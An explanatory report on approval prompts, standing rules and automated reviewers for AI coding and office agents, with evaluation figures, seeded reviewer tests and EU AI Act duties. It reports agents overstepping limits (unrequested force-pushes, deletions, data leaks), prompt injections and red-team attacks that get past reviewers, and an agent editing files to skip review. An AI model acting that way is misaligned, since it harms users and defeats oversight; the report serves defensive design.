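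Data-flow rules can also reduce the number of prompts, because a person has to approve only the actions that the system can't show are permitted. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues, basic rules cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that knew the rules and planned around them cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It could also ask the user to vouch for data. If an email lists ten jobs, vouching for the email once replaces ten approvals. This works well if the user reads the email carefully, but if they miss an instruction that an attacker added, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

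CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the planning model's whole program before any tool runs. Suppose a company requires its security team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks that approval step, the checker rejects it and shows the planning model which sequence of steps would break the rule, so the model can try again. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

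### When users write the rules

Standing rules seem like a good way to give users control without constant interruptions. Yan's August 2026 experiment tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds. They all supervised the same 18 agent actions in a simulated day, seven of them unrequested. One group, whose results appeared earlier, had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

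People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that most of the rules didn't decide anything. The 35 people in this group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and 10 said "allow". The unrequested actions then went as follows:

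| Rule that applied | Unrequested actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| All | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. The "never" rules worked but also blocked 11 actions the task required.

This doesn't fully explain the result, because the group asked to approve every action also relied on prompts. That group approved 40% of the unrequested actions, while the people with rules approved 67% of those they were asked about. Part of this gap arises because "never" rules had already blocked actions that people would have refused. But that can't explain why more unrequested actions ran overall in the group with rules (60%, compared with 40%). People who had set up rules may have felt protected and checked the prompts less carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

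The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. People with rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set up the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The day was simulated, so nobody risked their own money or data. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the group with rules, but the result was similar among the earlier recruits.

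Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user a chance to cancel. Nobody has tested whether either would have closed the gap.

Rules in everyday language also need software that can identify which tools spend, send or delete. When Yan had a model classify tools by their descriptions, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Such a rule is too unreliable to be the only protection against a serious loss.

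### When "don't ask again" covers everything

People who are tired of prompts often write rules that allow far more than they intended. For example, an agent might keep asking to run `python format.py`, which tidies up code, until the user allows every command that starts with `python`. The `python` command runs whatever code it is given, so the rule allows every Python program on the machine and any that the agent writes later.

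Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so either 48% or about 24% of all active users had a rule that let the agent run almost anything. Other users skip the rules and use the mode that bypasses prompts.

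Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox switched off.

When a user turns on Claude Code's automated reviewer, the program suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and restores them when the user switches to another mode. A better rule would allow only `python format.py`, though even that is too broad if the agent can rewrite format.py. The harness can check that the file hasn't changed, or run it in a sandbox. In a tight sandbox, even a rule that lets an interpreter run any code does little harm, because the sandbox limits what the code can reach.

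### Whether agents know when to ask

If users write poor rules, the agent might decide for itself when to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one pair, the user wants to clean up generated files, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Across 12 such pairs, making the action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Reversibility therefore affected some models' choices much less than others', although several pairs also differed in other ways.

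All ten models asked for permission less often when they carried out the tasks themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several respects, and the instructions for carrying out the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, an agent that gives sensible answers about hypothetical actions may not stop before taking a risky one.

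People disagree about when an agent should ask. The three students who labelled the 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them. When a written rule settled the matter, the three models that Pochampally tested made the right decision at least 97% of the time. But these cases were clear and artificial, and an agent under attack may not follow its rules as well. A designer should therefore tell the agent the rule, so that it proposes fewer forbidden actions, and have the harness enforce the same rule in case the agent breaks it.

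## Letting another model review the action

Some decisions depend too much on context for a fixed rule. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. A rule could ban every force-push or allow every one, but only the conversation shows whether the user agreed to this one. An automated reviewer can read the conversation and decide in a few seconds.

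Anthropic introduced such a reviewer, called auto mode, for Claude Code in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April as an alternative to manual approval. Most of the published results come from these two companies' evaluations of their own products.

### From proposal to verdict

In auto mode, a proposed action goes through up to five steps, according to Anthropic's documentation and its March account of the design:

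1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. If none of them settles the matter, it lets the agent read files and edit files in the project, with a few exceptions.
2. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands, to the reviewer, together with the user's messages, most of the agent's earlier tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file.
3. The reviewer makes a quick first pass, which leans towards blocking and gives no reasons.
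4. If the first answer is "block", the reviewer goes through the same material again and reasons before answering.
5. If the second answer is also "block", the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

The default policy blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, changing a live system and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Replying "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user must name the branch.

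The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action and keeps hostile text in a web page away from the reviewer. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions, which go further than the user wanted. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

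According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer also receives the agent's visible updates and tool results, and can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. Apollo Research, which tested auto mode for Anthropic, explains in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) that a reviewer needs the full context to decide well, but that more text costs more, takes longer and gives an attacker more chances to plant instructions.

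| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that need to go beyond the sandbox or otherwise require approval | Most actions other than reading files and editing project files |
| After a refusal | The agent must find a safer way or ask the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | Codex interrupts the agent after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Approval prompts return after 3 in a row, or 20 in total |

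The user can also overrule a refusal. In Codex, this permits one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer still checks and may refuse again. When Claude Code runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask, so repeated refusals leave the action blocked while the agent carries on with other work.

### Ten thousand actions and three questions

In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions described earlier, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

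The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate what the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues measured its recall, the share of harmful cases it refuses, on three tests:

| Test | What the reviewer had to do | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | Refuse the action | 90.3% |
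| Synthetic prompt injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | Refuse the action | 99.3% |
| The hard set of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that watch agents | Refuse at least one action in the session | 96.1% |

The 99.3% recall on prompt injections excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them lowers it to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That may be right, but it means the company decides both what its product should block and which misses matter.

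The 96.1% is easy to misread because one refusal anywhere in a session counts as a success. A reviewer that refused 1% of actions at random would succeed by this measure in 63% of sessions with 100 reviewed actions (1 − 0.99^100). The refusal might also come after the damage is done.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely blocks harmless actions. The figure is weaker evidence of good judgement, because users approve almost everything, including some harmful actions.

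Anthropic's March tests show what a reviewer gives up to avoid interrupting people:

| | Real actions blocked unnecessarily (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cut unnecessary blocks from about 850 to 40, but the reviewer then missed more than twice as many overeager actions. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

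In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might identify a force-push as destructive but treat "clean up the PR" as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

### What the tester adds as a second check

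In the study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands the testers saw. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers did not refuse. The testers refused 143, including six that auto mode did not block.

The testers refused 143 commands. Auto mode had allowed six of those, so both caught the other 137. Auto mode allowed 116 commands in total, so the other 110 got past both.

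| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the model would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, lowering the unsafe approval rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. To get that improvement, 1,053 people would have had to answer prompts throughout their sessions.

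The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode had allowed, so they helped least where the model had failed. That 5% is barely above the 3% refusal rate for all Claude Code permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. Six refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but a designer shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if the person and the model made independent mistakes.

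The comparison is weak evidence about how careful reviewers with time to investigate would do. Anthropic also didn't report how often auto mode blocked the harmless commands in this study, so the comparison includes only one of the two error rates. A reviewer that blocked 89% of commands, whether harmful or harmless, would have had the same score. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far more selective, but that figure comes from different commands and an earlier version of auto mode.

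### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People working on live systems have good reason to keep manual approval, and their mistakes do more damage. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, and 24 in each group contained serious harm, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions.

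Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions and noted which ones auto mode missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context and stricter rules about data, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% figure includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, but the improvement also appeared on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the set also started with a 12% miss rate, the new rate would be about 8% (6% still missed, plus 2% of the other 88%).

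Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real work, since the attacks were artificial and more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes. It doesn't report whether the new version also blocked more harmless actions. The attacks predate the changes, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who had studied the new version.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full access turns off. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review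 since the test. Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

### When a model can judge what a person can't

A model has an advantage over a person when an action is hard to read or takes too long to check. It can recognise an obscure command, follow a 200-line script and compare a cloud role with the original request much faster than a person can. It also doesn't get tired. In the tester study, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted.

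These advantages don't help when the deciding fact is missing. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran an agent in auto mode on their 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and 64 of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the built-in reviewer with one that received a report of what each command had done in a trial run. Only seven tasks ended in harm, although both reviewers used the same model. (That model came from OpenAI, so the first result isn't a measurement of auto mode as Anthropic ships it.)

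A reviewer needs a capable model as well as context. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the reports to a weaker reviewer, it blocked 4.9% of the harmless twins instead of 53.9%, but harm didn't fall. The stronger reviewer took about three seconds per decision with or without the reports, and adding them raised the average cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

Anthropic has added facts to its reviewer's input for the same reason. Besides checking whether a git push is going to a public repository, as described earlier, the reviewer is now told whether the project has uncommitted changes. The command `git reset --hard` discards such changes, so it can be harmless when there are none but destroy a day's work otherwise. Claude Code now runs `git status` before such commands and passes on the result, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

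Sometimes the best response to a missing fact is to make the agent supply it. For example, the command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes whatever folder the variable VAR names. If the conversation doesn't show which folder that is, any reviewer, human or model, would have to guess. Auto mode blocks the command in that case, and the agent can try again with the full path written out.

Auto mode can also lose a restriction the user stated earlier. It enforces an instruction such as "don't push" by reading it in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold throughout.

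### Actions the reviewer allows or never receives

Vague requests are a harder problem, because the user may be the only one who knows the missing fact. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the March version of auto mode 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. It failed to block 81.0% of the actions the researchers judged it should have blocked.

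The reviewer never saw 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits to project files, which skip review. When an agent lacked the usual command for a clean-up task, it often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect. Of the 160 actions the reviewer did receive, it approved 70.3% of the harmful ones and 68.1% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The requests were deliberately ambiguous and the product has changed since, so these figures don't describe ordinary use today. They suggest that an agent should ask what the user means before proposing an action, because a reviewer can't work out instructions the user never gave.

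Reviewing every edit would close the gap but could block a lot of unfinished, harmless work. Apollo Research describes this as a problem of timing. A reviewer can step in when the agent introduces a risky change, before it does any harm, or wait until the agent runs or publishes the change, which leaves fewer chances to stop it.

An automated reviewer may also allow harmful actions that don't match its criteria for danger. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ajar* on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They checked whether each of five permission systems would allow calls the task didn't need. For example, when the task was to update a rent payment, an unneeded call might redirect a different payment to a stranger. They weighted the calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment to someone else counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read.

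Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while the four other systems, in their standard configurations, allowed between 8% and 13%. But it refused at most 2.5% of the calls permitted for the tasks, compared with 5% to 40% for the others on the same calls. The comparison is rough because the test gave auto mode no record of earlier steps and counted only the calls its agent proposed. The results fit auto mode's design, since Anthropic built it to block destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, not everything a task doesn't require. An agent that handles payments still needs narrow permissions because the reviewer may not stop an unnecessary transfer.

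Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it. In March it wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tests found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. They also caution that it doesn't defend against an agent that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

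If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's policy. For example, a designer can give the agent write access to one extra folder, or allow `cargo test` but not every `python` command. If the reviewer wrongly approves an action, that action can go beyond the sandbox's limits, so anything that must never happen has to be blocked in a way the reviewer can't override, such as by keeping the necessary credential off the machine.

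## Choosing what still goes to a person, and testing the result

A sandbox, a standing rule, an automated reviewer and an approval prompt can all stop the same harmful action, so a designer has to decide which to use for which actions. To do that, the designer first needs a list of everything the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes compiling this inventory as the provider's basic task in complying with EU law, and says it should cover the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

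Each action on the list then goes through six steps and stops at the first one that settles it:

1. If the agent never needs the action, make it impossible. An agent that reconciles invoices has no use for a key that publishes software, so it shouldn't have one. This limit takes up nobody's attention and works while the user is asleep.
2. If the agent does need the action, make it reversible. A deletion can become a move to a recoverable store, so nobody has to judge it in advance.
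3. If nobody could undo the action, let software check whatever it can verify, such as whether a hash matches or an account number is on file. An automated reviewer can take the questions that depend on the conversation. Both need a way to answer "unknown", and only the unknown cases go further.
4. Translate what remains into a consequence that a person can read, with the user's own instruction beside it.
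5. Send it to someone who knows what the action does and what the user wanted, and who has time to look. Mitchell and colleagues add that this person shouldn't benefit from the output they are approving.
6. If no such person exists, refuse the action when a mistake would be serious. Otherwise allow it and keep a record. Asking for approval at this point would only leave a log entry suggesting that somebody had checked.

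Asking a person comes late in this order because human attention is the scarcest resource and, on the evidence so far, often the least reliable check. Many products instead ask a person first, probably because an approval prompt is the easiest control to build.

Suppose the agent tries to email report.csv to the outside auditor. The task requires an email to the auditor, so the designer can't prohibit it, and nobody can recall the email once it is sent. Software can trace where the file came from. If the file contains raw invoice rows, the harness blocks the email, and if it contains only totals, the harness sends it. If the record has a gap, the harness refers the decision to the finance manager with this message: "This file was built from raw invoice rows. The record doesn't show whether the agent removed them. You asked for summary totals only." The manager then opens the file and checks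 for invoice rows. If the file is encrypted and nobody can open it, the harness blocks the email and tells the agent to rebuild the file from the totals.

The email has to wait until the manager has looked at it. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) argues that consequential actions in general have to wait for review, because monitoring them afterward can't prevent them.

Before the first hard case arrives, the designer should decide which actions count as "serious", such as any payment above £500 or any transfer of customer data outside the company. Otherwise, someone with a deadline will set the threshold on the spot. If the last step keeps blocking an action that people need, the task needs redesigning. For example, a reviewer can't read a nightly upload of encrypted backups, but a rule that names the files and the destination can allow it.

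### Three ways to review 720 actions

The snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of which needed approval, gives realistic volumes for a calculation. Everything else below is an assumption, and some of the numbers are invented:

- Ten of the 720 actions are harmful, and none of the other 9,280 are. (Invented.)
- A person who approves every boundary action catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, like Anthropic's testers. They refuse 3% of the harmless ones, like Claude Code's users, and take 16.3 seconds each, the median for a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.
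- An automated reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions, close to what Anthropic and OpenAI each report from one of their own tests, and refuses 0.9% of the harmless ones. Its refusals stand.
- In the third arrangement, the automated reviewer also picks out 20 actions that it would have approved with some doubt and sends them to a person. These 20 include half of the harmful actions it would have missed. (Invented.)
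- For those 20, the person sees a display like the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They catch 75.8% of the harmful actions, refuse 14.2% of the harmless ones and take 33.2 seconds each, as volunteers did with the ledger.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions refused | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves all 720 | 8.6 | 21 | 3 hours 16 minutes |
| An automated reviewer decides all 720 | 1.0 | 6 | None |
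| An automated reviewer decides 700 and a person 20 | 0.6 | 9 | 11 minutes |

In the first row, the number of misses is 10 × 0.864 and the time is 720 × 16.3 seconds. In the third row, an average of 0.5 harmful actions never reach the person, who approves 24.2% of the other 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.242, or about 0.6 misses.

The assumption of ten harmful actions doesn't fit the snapshot. A reviewer that caught nine would have refused at least nine actions, but the real one refused seven. Either fewer than ten were harmful, or the reviewer missed more than calculated. The assumed number doesn't affect the ranking, because all three miss counts are proportional to it. With one harmful action instead of ten, the miss counts would be 0.86, 0.10 and 0.06.

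Combining rates from different studies is a bigger problem. The testers were busy with a coding task, the volunteers had nothing to do but review, and the companies wrote or selected the cases for their own reviewers. Nobody has measured all three on the same actions, and an action that fools the model may well fool the person too. When Anthropic gave people and its reviewer the same commands, the people refused only about 5% of those the reviewer had let through. At that rate, the third arrangement would let 0.97 harmful actions run, and the 11 minutes would make almost no difference. Those testers didn't have the ledger, so the true figure could be anywhere between 0.97 and the earlier estimate.

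These figures also depend on the assumption that refusals are final. In the snapshot, three of the seven refusals ended with the agent asking the user. If the same share of the nine blocked harmful actions reached a user who approved 24% of them, about 0.9 more would run, nearly doubling the misses in the second row. A prompt that follows a refusal therefore needs a display at least as good as any other prompt's, and it needs to include the reason for the refusal.

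### Which 20 actions to send

Under the table's assumptions, the 20 escalations prevent one harmful action for every 29 minutes of a person's time. Having a person review every action prevents one for every 2.4 hours. If the automated reviewer instead picked 20 at random from the actions it would have approved, a person would spend nearly nine hours for each harmful action prevented. Almost all the value of escalation comes from choosing the right cases, so a designer should test whether the reviewer escalates the actions it would otherwise misjudge.

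Systems seem to differ in how well they flag the cases they would get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, probably because the second was better at flagging such cases.

AI companies already send people a much smaller share of cases when they monitor their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering. This is monitoring rather than approval, but it has the same weakness, because no person sees a harmful transcript that the filter drops.

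### Whether people can still judge the few that reach them

Mitchell and colleagues published the most direct objection to this approach in August 2026. They argue that using agents wears down the abilities a good overseer needs ("Oversight degrades the overseer"). For example, a programmer who lets an agent write all the database code gradually forgets how migrations go wrong. When the agent then proposes a dangerous migration, the only person who could refuse it no longer recognises the danger.

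The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they have to step in. A procedure that sends a person only 20 hard cases out of 10,000 seems to create the same conditions.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened in a product. Tired users approve quickly, especially when an explanation is fluent. If a developer treats these approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next model on them, the model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users then look even less closely.

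The usual reply is that attention is scarce and should go where it changes the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this, and one of their recommendations is to save expert attention for decisions that need human judgement. Answering 720 prompts wouldn't maintain anyone's skills either, because approving a `git push` gives a programmer no practice with databases.

The two positions are therefore easier to combine than they look. People keep a skill by using it, so Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to regularly do the underlying work without AI, and suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. In the worked example, replacing full manual approval with 20 escalations frees about three hours per 10,000 actions, and a team could use one of those hours to write migrations by hand. But a company may not set aside any of that time for practice.

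There is still little good evidence of lasting damage. Some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and some comes from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. That is a good reason for a company to use seeded tests to measure whether its reviewers get worse over the months.

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places a known bad action, made harmless, among a reviewer's real prompts. A company can adapt the design of Anthropic's tester study, which changed only the text on the screen:

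1. Write bad actions of the kinds the team fears, each with a harmless twin. Use invented names and keys.
2. At a random moment, have the harness hold a real action and show a seed in its place. There is no tool call behind the seed, so there is nothing to run.
3. Record the answer, how long it took, and whether the reviewer opened any supporting evidence.
4. Tell the reviewer straight away that it was a test, then show the real action for a separate decision.
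5. After a miss, ask the reviewer what they expected to happen.

The second step deliberately breaks the rule that a prompt must match the action behind it. An attacker who controlled this step could show a harmless prompt and run something else, so the harness must never treat the answer to a seed as permission for a real action.

The question in the last step separates the two kinds of failure. A reviewer who says "I didn't really read it" was inattentive, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a rotation or more training. If the reviewer read every word and still expected something harmless, the prompt is at fault. Telling reviewers their results promptly may also help them improve, as it seemed to in *Looks Fine to Me*.

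A few seeds are enough to reveal a very bad approval step. If reviewers miss half of all harmful actions, the chance that they catch the first five seeds is about 3%. It takes many more seeds to show that reviewers are good. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n seeds in a row is (1 − m)^n. When reviewers catch all n, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

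| Seeds, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If no seeds are missed, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of seeds, or 6% for 50 seeds. One miss raises it to about 9%. The formula assumes that each seed is an independent trial, so results from one person answering all 50 mainly measure that person's miss rate. The bound also applies only to the kinds of action tested, since catching 50 versions of `rm -rf` doesn't show that anyone would notice raw invoice rows in an attachment.

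Good routing slows this test because it sends people fewer prompts. If one prompt in 100 is a seed, 50 seeds take 5,000 prompts. A team that gets 20 escalations per 10,000 actions would need about 2.5 million actions to produce that many prompts. It could make one prompt in ten a seed, but people watch more closely when they expect bad actions, so their score would overstate how well they usually do. For most teams, the best compromise is probably to pool several months of results and accept a wide margin of error.

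The harmless twins show how often reviewers approve legitimate actions. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends measuring decision time and workload too. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay the same, or that don't rise when the actions get more complicated. These signs are ambiguous because reviewers also speed up as they become experts, so the signs are better used to decide where to place seeds than to judge a person.

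Some seeds should enter before the automated reviewer, as inert calls that the harness discards whatever the verdict. Suppose the reviewer receives 100 seeds, blocks 90, approves five and escalates five to a person, who refuses four. The person's unsafe approval rate is 20%, but six of the 100 seeds are approved overall, and testing only the person would miss the five that the reviewer approved.

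Mitchell and colleagues point out that all this is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to rate employees. Reviewers who fear for their jobs will learn to spot the seeded cases, and the score will no longer measure what it should. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and it is safer to use the results to assess the approval step than to assess individuals.

The results can also help determine how much freedom the agent gets. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose, as a rule of thumb, widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of several safeguards, including failure detection and safe recovery. A team could apply this rule separately to each type of action. Catching fifty seeds that involve file deletions would then be a reason to relax the rules on deletion but not on payments.

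### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

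- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Reversing or stopping an agent's actions can be difficult. Nobody can reverse a sent email, and stopping a database migration halfway through may leave the database unusable. The designer has to provide for both reversing and stopping before the agent starts.

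Article 14 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an approval prompt is one possible way to comply. A prompt that shows a masked string and an "Allow" button is hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret the output correctly. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

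The requirement doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk, while one that edits a company's website probably isn't. Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which could happen quickly to an agent that its maker keeps updating. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August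 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A related duty already requires companies that provide or use AI systems in general to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although under the amended text they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also argue that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. To show that its oversight works, a company would do better to present seeded test results than a training certificate.

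### Who answers for an approval nobody could judge

Suppose a programmer approves `cargo build`, and a malicious library steals the company's keys. The log shows the programmer's name beside "approved". People may want to hold the programmer responsible, since nobody else had the chance to refuse.

Holding approvers accountable has some merit, because people who never answer for their approvals have little reason to read the requests. Responsibility can also be lost when many parties share a decision. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* describes how a model provider, an evaluator, an infrastructure operator and a human approver can each have a part while none of them is clearly responsible for preventing harm.

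But blaming the programmer would not have prevented the theft, because a careful programmer would have approved the same command. The people who could have prevented it are those who gave the build access to the keys and made a person's click the only safeguard. If they can blame whoever clicked, they have less reason to fix the setup. The fairest rule is that approvers share responsibility for actions they could have checked, such as `rm -rf ~/Documents`, and whoever designed or deployed the approval step is responsible for the rest.

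Blame is hardest to assign when approvers knew they didn't understand the action. A finance manager who grants a cloud role they can't interpret has taken a risk with other people's systems, but how much blame they deserve depends on what else they could have done. If refusing would have stopped their work for a day and there was nobody to ask, the company had more or less decided for them. A third button, "I can't judge this", passes the action to someone else without disadvantaging the person who pressed it. Anyone who chooses "Allow" instead is then claiming to have understood. Designers can also use the button presses to find which prompts are failing.

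The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A company that asks its finance manager to approve cloud roles would struggle to show that it had done this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and recommends that an identifiable party answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and its guardrails. For a company's coding agent, that might be the head of engineering, whose name would then appear in the log beside the programmer's.
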